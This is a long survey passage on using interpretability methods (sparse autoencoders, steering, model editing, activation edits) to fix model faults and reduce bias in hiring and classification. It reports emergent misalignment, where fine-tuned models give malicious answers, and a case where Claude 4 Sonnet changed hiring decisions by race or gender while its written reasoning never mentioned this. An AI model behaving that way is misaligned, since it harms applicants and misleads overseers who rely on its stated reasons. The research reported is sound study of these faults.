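Most models have no built-in concepts, so researchers look for them afterwards, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE approximates an activation x, a list of numbers inside the model, as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each z is that feature's strength on this input, and most z's are zero. The term b is a constant. A program can switch off feature 1 by subtracting z₁d₁ from the activation while the model is running, or amplify it by adding more of d₁. This is called steering, and it does not change the model's weights.

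Steering one feature can disturb others, because an SAE has many more features than the activation has numbers, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, an activation of two numbers might contain feature 1, with direction d₁ = (1, 0), at strength 3 and feature 2, with direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), at strength 2. The activation is then (4.2, 1.6). If a later layer measures feature 2 by how far the activation points along d₂, it gets 4.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 3.8. Switching off feature 1 changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6) and lowers that measurement to 2.0, about half its earlier value, even though the edit targeted only feature 1.

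The best-known practical attempt is Sieve, by Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *sieve coding*. A company called Benchify wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by running it on many generated inputs. The tests were not supposed to use regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, but the model kept using them. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed Python code, which took about nine hours of computing on one high-end chip. They picked out features that were active when the model wrote regular expressions, and steered it away from them. (Lee and colleagues describe Sieve the other way round, as promoting those features.)

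Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Karvonen and colleagues also compared their SAE features with directions learned from labelled examples, and report that the SAE features did better. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, Marks wrote that this work, if the claim is true, is the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice rather than one set up for the purpose.

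He guessed that someone skilled at generating artificial data could produce examples good enough for the labelled approach to win, and he put the chance that the team had been unlucky with its examples at about 30%. He was more surprised that steering had fewer side effects than rewording the instructions. He thought this was because the instructions were too long for the model to follow them all, so fixing one fault in the prompt led to another. He expected the problem to disappear with larger models, which follow long instructions better.

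A reader then asked why nobody had simply checked the output for regular expressions and regenerated it when it contained one. Marks agreed that the team should test this. Pai, one of Sieve's developers, reported that repeating the instruction just before the model wrote its answer had not helped, but called this "very circumstantial evidence". Regular expressions are unusually easy for a program to recognise, which made the fault well suited both to measuring a repair and to the filter the reader proposed.

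### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a fact was stored in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, hardly helped to choose where to edit it. Much research assumes that engineers should first locate a behaviour in the model and then intervene there, as the engineers did in Sieve.

They located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

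1. Give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record the probability of the right answer. For "Seattle" it was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns:

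tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If copying the activations around layer 17 brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 50%, which would suggest that those layers carry much of the fact.

Then they edited the fact. ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes one matrix of weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Hase and colleagues measured success by how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of how far it could have risen:

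rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

They did this for 652 facts at nine different layers. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, layers with a high tracing effect should have a high rewrite score. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

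Those percentages slightly exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and goals, where success varied more, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. This held even when the goal was to erase a fact rather than replace it, which is closer to what an engineer wants when a model has learned something harmful.

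Tracing did best on a task designed to resemble it as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even on that task, an engineer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit one of the early or middle layers.

The inference fails because tracing measures where the information is on its way through the model, while editing depends on where a change will have the desired effect on the output. There may be many such places. Suppose each layer adds points to the possible next words, and tracing correctly finds that layer 17 adds 5 to "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to "Paris" makes "Paris" win by 10 to 5 without changing layer 17. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override what others have accumulated. They still find this puzzling, because later layers depend on getting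 the right input from earlier ones, and they leave the explanation to future work.

Tracing contributed to the design of the editing method. It drew attention to the activations at the last word of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets those. But users could not use tracing to determine which layer to edit for a given fact.

Many papers claim that a behaviour is located in a particular part of a model because editing that part changes the behaviour. Hase and colleagues' results make this weak evidence, because editing another part might have had the same effect. A better experiment would compare the edit with equally large edits in several other places. Their study covers only short English statements of fact in two models, the larger of which has 6 billion parameters, and other kinds of behaviour may be more localised.

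### Comparisons with simple methods

An engineer can change a language model's behaviour by prompting it or fine-tuning it on examples. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared such methods with steering. Each method had to make a model express a given concept while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive at this task or at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The best detection method was much simpler. It averages the activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it, and uses the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction.

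Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal. They argue that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, and report that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. An SAE offers tens of thousands of features, and the one with the most fitting label is not necessarily the one that best changes the output, so results depend a good deal on how researchers choose features.

An earlier result also favours SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024) used a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". When SAEs were chosen by a rule that needed little compute, their features edited the model's answer as well as features built from labelled examples did. Researchers had already studied this task in great detail, so they knew what the features ought to represent, which an engineer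 facing a new fault wouldn't know.

Steering only when it is needed requires a feature that reliably detects the behaviour. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE features did better on some datasets, but not consistently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that linear probes were also better at detecting harmful requests, especially when the requests differed from those in the training data. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

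All these comparisons are between a trained SAE and another method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had hardly learned their features, much as Adebayo and colleagues had compared saliency maps from trained and scrambled networks. In one baseline, the directions d were random and fixed. In another, called soft-frozen, they started at random and could move only a limited distance during training.

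In the editing test, a program has to change one fact about a city without changing the others. It might replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

| Directions in the SAE | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
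| Soft-frozen | up to 0.78 |
| Random | 0.57–0.62 |

Random features did not match learned ones as closely as the paper's abstract suggests. It compares 0.73 for the baselines with 0.72 for trained SAEs, but only the soft-frozen baseline did that well, and it isn't very random. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a lot of learning. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 on this measure, since every other fact would survive. Relative to that score, the truly random directions gained about half as much as the trained ones. That is still surprisingly good for features that mean nothing, probably because the test involves learning which features to swap. With more than 70,000 to choose from, some combination will be useful.

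A second experiment bears more directly on the names people give to features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If real models are similar, an SAE may have no feature for a rare behaviour that an engineer wants to remove. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

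### Why a named feature may fail elsewhere

People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is a guess about the texts they haven't read. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which the guess was wrong. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature for refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request. The feature came from activations on conversations, and it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

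An SAE learns features that reproduce its training activations well. In conversations, whether the model is about to refuse strongly affects what comes next, so a refusal feature helps reproduce the activations. Web pages rarely contain a model refusing anything, so other features may describe those activations better. The setting also matters when repairing a model, because a team that switched off a feature after testing it only on conversations would not know how the change affected the way the model handles documents.

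Sometimes the data is not enough to determine what a unit represents. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model trained on sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit in the model is active for all of them and makes the translation masculine. It might represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from a profession, or it might represent "male", in which case the model is using gender correctly. An engineer who switched the unit off to remove a bias could leave the model unable to translate sentences about men correctly. Distinguishing the two would require sentences about female doctors and male nurses, which the training data lacks.

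Lee and colleagues list two further problems with repairing a model by editing its features. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. A team can check for these problems by testing whether the feature does what its name implies. If the feature really stands for regular expressions, switching it off should remove them from Python and JavaScript code and leave code that never needed them unchanged.

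### Keeping a concept out of training

Steering has to continue for as long as the model is in use. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the named feature during training instead. They wanted to prevent what researchers call emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The obvious repair is to add training examples of good behaviour, but a team may not have any that cover the questions that matter. Their method works like this:

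1. Use an SAE, or a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation, to find directions in the activations that are relevant to the fine-tuning.
2. Look at the texts that activate each direction, and pick out the ones that represent something undesirable.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original data, but remove those directions from the activations throughout. For a direction d of length 1, this means replacing x with x − (x·d)d.

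With those directions missing, the model has to learn the task in some other way. Casademunt and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no change to the training data and no loss of performance on the task. This is one of the better examples of an explanation leading to a repair, because a person used the explanation to decide what the model should not learn from, and the behaviour was measured on questions outside the training data. The person did have to know what to look for, and Step 2 is much easier when the unwanted behaviour is malice than when it is a reliance on slightly darker film.

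OpenAI studied the same phenomenon in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers compared SAE features before and after the harmful fine-tuning and found several that had become more active. The one that most strongly controlled the misaligned answers was a feature they named "toxic persona", and its activity could predict whether a model would be misaligned. The researchers also changed this feature and observed the effect on the answers, which makes the diagnosis much stronger than one based only on a plausible label.

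Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its behaviour, and a team could do that without knowing about the feature. The feature may be more useful for detecting that a model needs this repair before anyone has thought of the questions that would reveal the problem.

### Overruling a driving agent with its own rules

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, left the network alone and corrected its decisions from outside. They worked with software agents that had learned by trial and error to play Pac-Man or to drive in a simulator. An agent often learns the right response to one situation and fails to apply it to another that differs only by a rotation or a reflection. Their procedure extracts what the agent has learned and applies it more widely:

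1. Run the agent for 600 episodes, and use LIME to find out which features of a situation matter to its choices.
2. Learn simple rules that describe those choices, such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". Keep only rules that are right at least 90% of the time.
3. Extend each rule using what people know about the game. The rule about north also applies to east, south and west. In driving, a rule about moving into the left lane has a counterpart for the right lane, and a rule about the nearest car applies to other cars.
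4. Run the agent again with each extended rule in force, so that the rule overrides the agent whenever the two disagree.
5. Keep the rules that significantly increase the agent's reward, and combine them as long as the reward keeps rising.

If an extended rule helps, the team has found a weakness and can describe it, because the agent knew what to do in one direction and not in another. Tappler and colleagues compared the corrected driving agents with the originals, and with agents trained for twice as long:

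| Average reward | Original | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The rules did better than the extra training in every row, though the gain at the intersection is small. Tappler and colleagues report that their largest improvement was 273%, and Rachum and colleagues repeat that figure, but the improvement calculated from the rewards for the fast highway is about 303%. In Pac-Man, the rules raised the reward by 20% to 52% on six levels, while extra training made almost no difference.

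The extra-training baseline shows that the agents were not simply undertrained, but it does not show that the rules had to come from the agent. As a control, Tappler and colleagues also tried random rules of similar length, built from the same feature values. The random rules exposed a weakness much less often than the extended ones on all six Pac-Man levels, but more often on three of the five driving tasks. On the merging task, 24% of the random rule sets improved the agent significantly, compared with 16% of the extended sets. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the symmetries they chose may not suit those tasks, or that the agents had other faults. They did not build a corrected agent from the best random rules, so nobody knows whether it would have driven just as well.

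The human contribution was knowing that left and right are alike. A programmer who knew this could have added mirrored situations to the agent's training without extracting any rules. Rachum and colleagues also point out that the study tested only one explanation method, so it doesn't show whether other methods would have exposed the same weaknesses.

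## Removing bias from a model

A repair can raise a model's average accuracy and still leave it much less accurate for one group of people than for another. A model is biased, in the sense that a repair can address, if there is a measured difference between groups in the outcomes people get or in the errors the model makes about them. Several measures are in common use. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, use these:

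- *Statistical parity*: the same share of each group gets the good outcome, such as a loan.
- *Equal opportunity*: among people who merit the good outcome, the same share of each group gets it.
- *Predictive parity*: among people who get the good outcome, the same share of each group merited it.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for a loan, and 50 from the first town would repay it but only 20 from the second would.

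| | Perfect model: first town | Perfect model: second town | Equal numbers: first town | Equal numbers: second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 50 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Share of good payers who get a loan | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of loans repaid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% |

A lender that predicts perfectly violates statistical parity. If it instead grants 35 loans in each town, it satisfies statistical parity but violates the other two measures. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites proofs of similar conflicts whenever the groups differ in how many people merit the outcome. Explaining the model can't settle which measure to use, because that depends on which mistakes people consider worse.

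### When "gender had no weight" is true

Many researchers expect explanations to make models fairer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, argues that explanations can uncover bias and thus ensure fair decisions. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues identified seven typical claims of this kind in 175 articles and raised serious caveats about them. In an earlier workshop version of the survey, they asked researchers to specify which kind of explanation helps whom to achieve which kind of fairness.

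Even uncovering the bias can be difficult when the explanation is true. Imagine a hiring model that ignores gender and rejects anyone with a gap in their career. The applicants are 100 men and 100 equally qualified women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have a career gap | 10 | 40 |
| Selected | 90% | 60% |

An employer uses a model that selects women at a rate 30 percentage points lower than men. When a rejected woman asks whether her gender counted against her, the employer correctly replies that gender had no weight. A counterfactual test would also show that changing the gender on her application would not change the decision. The employer could discover the disparity by counting whom the model selected, without explaining any of its decisions.

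The career gap is a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about which group a person belongs to. Deleting the gender column would change nothing, because the model doesn't use it. If the model had used gender, deleting the column and retraining might shift some of the weight to the career gap.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, propose checking for statistical parity by testing whether the Shapley values for the protected feature are close to zero. Whether the hiring model passes depends on how the values are calculated. One version fills in unknown columns without regard to the known ones, and it gives gender a score of exactly zero. Another version fills them in based on what the known columns imply. Knowing only that an applicant is a woman then lowers her expected chance of selection from 75% to 60%, while learning her gender after her career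 history changes nothing. The average of those two effects is −7.5 points for every woman and +7.5 for every man. The second version reveals the bias, but only by giving a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses.

Jain and colleagues tried their check on data from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They had no access to the system, so they trained an imitation with race as one of its inputs. The average size of race's Shapley value was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race. That is good evidence that COMPAS's scores differed by race, but the imitation could have relied on race even if the original had relied only on proxies for race.

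Critics cited by Pi (2023) in *Beyond XAI* also object that explanation methods often check whether a model recognises features tied to a protected group, when the bias may be in the data. Such checks resemble "fairness through unawareness", the hope that a model can't discriminate by an attribute it never sees. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a review of commercial hiring tools which found that excluding protected attributes does not prevent unequal outcomes. Removing names and pronouns may not be enough either, according to *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026). It gives the example of an abandoned Amazon recruiting model, which was trained on data from a mostly male workforce and penalised terms associated with female applicants.

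Removing every proxy for a trait such as race can leave a model with nothing to predict from. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) could predict people's sex or race from the other columns in all four datasets they studied. When they kept only the columns in a law student dataset that had no measurable relation to race, every model they trained gave the same answer for every student. In hospital data, ten columns that revealed very little about a patient's sex were still enough for a useful model. An explanation might list the proxies, but someone has to decide which ones the model may use.

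The definition of fairness that Popoola and Sheppard propose implicitly requires the same decision. Two people who are alike in every relevant way should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whatever group they belong to. The hiring model passes if a career gap is relevant to the job, because it treats men and women with gaps alike. If a gap isn't relevant, the model fails, because 40% of the women and only 10% of equally qualified men get the explanation "rejected for a career gap".

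They also describe the opposite problem, which they call procedural bias. A model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. If both took on the same extra debt, the model might reject only one. Explanations could reveal this difference, which a count of approvals would miss. However, Pi warns, as do Popoola and Sheppard, that people can make after-the-fact explanations look fair when the model is not.

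### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An honest explanation may also be more accurate for some people than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME, Shapley values and two kinds of simple stand-in model, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model. They measured each explanation's *fidelity*, meaning how often the answer it implies matches the model's real answer, and compared groups. These are the results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points:

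| What the model predicts | Average fidelity minus that of the worst-served group | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| High income (two sexes) | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care (two sexes) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (two racial groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A team that checked only the average would greatly overestimate how accurate the bar-exam explanations were for one of the groups. The group with the least accurate explanations isn't always a minority. In the income data, LIME must have been less accurate for men, who make up about two thirds of the people. If it had been less accurate for women, the first figure in that row would have been about 14 points instead of 6.9.

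Shapley values showed no such differences when they covered every column, because completeness makes them add up to the model's real output. Differences appeared when the researchers used fewer columns, as people often do to make an explanation easier to read.

Unequal fidelity can make a fair model look biased, or a biased one look fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error for group 1 − average error for group 2

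where each gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, and an error is the explanation's answer minus the model's answer. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 60% of women, but a stand-in for it approves 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who looks at the stand-in will see a bias of ten points that the model doesn't have. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a stand-in can be wrong about many individual women and still show the right gap.

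The researchers tried to make the explanations themselves fairer. Giving extra weight to the examples that LIME fitted badly reduced the differences on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting the decision tree mostly didn't help.

Making the neural network fairer worked better. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict a person's group from the model's outputs, and trains the model to make that prediction less accurate. It requires no explanation of the model. On the bar-exam data, it reduced the gap in predicted pass rates between groups from 14 points to 9, and the gap in the decision tree's fidelity from 7.4 points to 0.8. But when the gap in pass rates was reduced to about one point, the model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which nearly achieved statistical parity but made the model useless for telling students apart.

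### Finding the training data behind a gap

A list of important features doesn't show where a model learned its bias. Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher to trace it to groups of training records that share a short description:

1. Train a model and measure its bias on a test set.
2. Search for descriptions, such as "women aged 45 or over", that fit at least 5% of the training records.
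3. Use influence functions to estimate how much the bias would fall without the records that fit each description.
4. List the descriptions with the largest estimated reductions for their size, and check them by retraining without those records.

They call the relative reduction the group's *responsibility*:

responsibility = (bias before − bias after) / bias before

If a gap of 20 points falls to 9 when a group is removed, that group's responsibility is 55%.

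For comparison, they fitted a decision tree to the influence of individual records and used its branches as descriptions. The table shows the group from each method that reduced the bias most, with bias measured as the violation of statistical parity:

| | Gopher: records removed | Gopher: fall in bias | Decision tree: records removed | Decision tree: fall in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (bias by age) | 5.0% | 55.2% | 5.6% | 33.1% |
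| High income (bias by sex) | 7.9% | 12.0% | 5.9% | 11% |
| Police frisking (bias by race) | 16.9% | 25.6% | 13.2% | 27% |

Gopher had a clear advantage only on credit risk, where women aged 45 or over accounted for more than half the bias. Even there, the decision tree's two best descriptions agreed with Gopher's when the researchers built the model with a different software library.

The size of these reductions is also uncertain. Pradhan and colleagues measured them on the same test set that the search used to decide which groups mattered, so they may be smaller on new data. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people. The results give relative reductions without the original gaps, so a reader can't tell how much bias remained. The results also don't include the retrained models' accuracy, though Pradhan and colleagues tried to protect it indirectly by favouring small groups.

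Gopher's preference for smaller groups hid the most useful finding about the income data. Married people's records gave their whole household's income, and most of the married people in the data were men, so being a married man appeared to raise a person's income. Removing all the married people's records, about 47% of the data, would have eliminated nearly all the bias, but the group was too large for Gopher's list. Someone who understood the problem would instead find out what each married person earned, which is a much better repair than deleting their records.

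Gopher can also suggest edits to the records. In the credit data, it suggested changing the women aged 45 or over to men under 45, which reduced the bias by 42.0%. An edit like this helps to identify the columns involved in the bias, but a lender that trained a model on the edited data would be using false records.

The comparison with a decision tree tests only whether Gopher is good at finding groups. A lender could also reduce bias without knowing which records caused it, by *reweighting* the training data, which means counting some records more heavily than others until group membership no longer predicts the label. Pradhan and colleagues did not compare Gopher with reweighting, so we can't tell from their experiment whether finding the cause led to a fairer model than reweighting would have.

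### Removing gender from a profession classifier

One way to remove bias is to reweight the training data. Suppose a classifier reads biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse, and its training data has 95 male and 5 female professors, and 5 male and 95 female nurses. If each female professor and each male nurse counts 19 times, gender no longer predicts profession in the reweighted data. Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer on a small balanced set.

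Both methods need at least some female professors and male nurses. With none, there is nothing to reweight. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed a method called SHIFT for this situation. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. A classifier that recognised gender would get every training example right. SHIFT then works as follows:

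1. Use SAEs to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the profession.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

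They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% means no relation. The worst group is the one the classifier got right least often.

| | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
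| Classifier based on named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is one of the strongest results for an explanation-guided repair. Accuracy for the worst group was higher with human judgement (76.0%) than with an automatic choice based on gender labels (62.9%). Marks and colleagues also planned to try SHIFT on individual neurons, but gave up because hardly any were interpretable.

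The last row shows a method that doesn't require explaining the model and is similar to retraining the last layer on balanced data. It matched SHIFT on average and did about three points better for the worst group, and nobody had to inspect 67 features. A team that has balanced examples should therefore try training on them first. SHIFT is most useful to a team that has no balanced examples and can't collect any.

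The researchers also knew that gender was the problem, because they had built the training set around it. They argue that SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, since the person only has to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. That may be true for nursing and gender, but less so for a subtle signal such as darker film. Switching off 55 of the 67 features at random would also be a useful comparison.

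Other researchers have repeated the experiment, often without the person. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the choice of features and turns the result into a score for SAEs:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced data − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original SHIFT closed 86% of the gap to the classifier trained on balanced data, and retraining closed all of it. For the worst group, they closed 76% and 96%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced human judgement, by choosing the features that contributed most to recognising gender in the balanced set. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it requires the balanced data that SHIFT was meant to do without. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) kept the human judgement and tested, on three language models,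 a faster way of finding the features. The faster method's accuracy was similar to SHIFT's, and for the worst group it equalled or beat every other method except training on balanced data.

People don't always choose the right features to switch off. In experiments with *FIND* (2020), which shows word clouds for a text network's features, crowd workers' choices reduced gender bias in an occupation classifier with little loss of performance. On two datasets of abusive messages, similar choices increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about one gender, so a worker could reasonably think they were relevant. The researchers then asked one person to switch off every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 out of 30. This reduced bias on both datasets, except on one measure for one dataset, which hardly changed. But many of those features also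 detected abuse, and the researchers concluded that it is very difficult to reduce bias while maintaining performance.

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) used explanations to edit the text instead of the model. The researchers trained a model to score applicants, using data with a gender bias built into the scores, and extracted the 20 words that mattered most in each résumé. They then removed the gendered words from the biographies and retrained the model, which made the scores for men and women more alike. Explanations can find words that a list of names and pronouns would miss, including some that reflect occupational stereotypes. The researchers argue that the new model can't reproduce the bias because it has no information about gender, but that claim is too strong if the text still contains proxies for gender. A safer test is to train a separate classifier to guess gender from the edited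 text, as *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* does.

### Race and gender in hiring models

Companies now use general-purpose language models to screen job applicants, and the easiest way to reduce the models' bias is to tell them not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in simple tests but often fails in realistic ones. They gave models 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the names to suggest that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman. With any of four warnings against bias, the models selected almost equal shares of each group for interviews.

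Then the researchers added details that an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings were still there, but the interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. When the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description, the bias stayed about the same.

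The models' written reasons would not have alerted an employer to the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four models with public weights:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in race, and average its activations for each group.
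2. Take the difference between the two averages as the direction for race. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u of length 1.
3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender, in every layer. For example, if the activations for Black and White candidates average 6 and 2 along u, b is 4, and every activation ends up at 4 along u. The rest of the activation stays the same. Removing the direction instead would put every activation at 0 along u, a value that may never occur in normal use. In early trials, that damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

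The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases, and always to less than 2.5. For Mistral Small 24B, a difference of 11 points almost disappeared. The warnings against bias stayed in the prompt throughout, so this was an improvement on prompting alone. The researchers also measured the effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| | MMLU before | MMLU after |
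|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

MMLU scores fell only slightly, except for the smallest model, but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model picks good candidates. In tests where the models had not been biased, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. This is reassuring, though a model could accept the same number of people and choose worse ones.

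The résumés in the main experiment differed only in their names, so deleting the names would have removed all the bias. A second experiment is therefore more informative. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni group. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, suggested a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory suggested a White one. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The edit greatly reduced this difference too, even though the researchers had not listed colleges as a proxy for race or used them to find the direction for race.

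Directions from invented scenarios also worked on real résumés, which is encouraging. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) to erase race from two smaller models. That attempt reduced bias by about half but transferred poorly between differently worded prompts.

The method depends less on an explanation than SHIFT does, because the researchers didn't need to find out why a particular model was biased. They decided in advance that race and gender should not count, and calculated the directions from labelled examples. They didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning on balanced hiring decisions, which would be the natural alternative for an engineer who has access to the weights.

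A team would have to repeat the measurements for each new model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on matched applications. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant difference. A correction that pushed every model towards hiring more Black applicants would have made the 2024 model more biased. Moving activations to the midpoint avoids this problem because it doesn't assume which group the model favours.

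Equal hiring rates in one test may not last if the model still associates race or gender with ability. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of several models that represents expertise, and changed the models' hiring rates by shifting activations along it. It also found that behavioural tests often underestimate how much a model distinguishes between groups internally. These distinctions don't bias outcomes unless they affect decisions, but the company descriptions in Karvonen and Marks's experiment show how a small change in the prompt can make them do so.

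Removing the directions for race and gender also does not remove bias against other groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. The training that companies use to make models helpful and safe had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. An employer that tested its repaired model only for race and gender would not detect the bias against disabled candidates.

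## Helping people overrule wrong or biased outputs

An employer that rents a biased hiring model usually can't retrain it or edit its activations. It can still reduce the harm by having a recruiter review each recommendation, overrule the wrong ones, and leave the correct ones alone. An explanation might help her notice that a recommendation is wrong. But it also gives her reasons to accept the recommendation, and these may persuade her even when it is wrong.

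### Over-reliance and under-reliance

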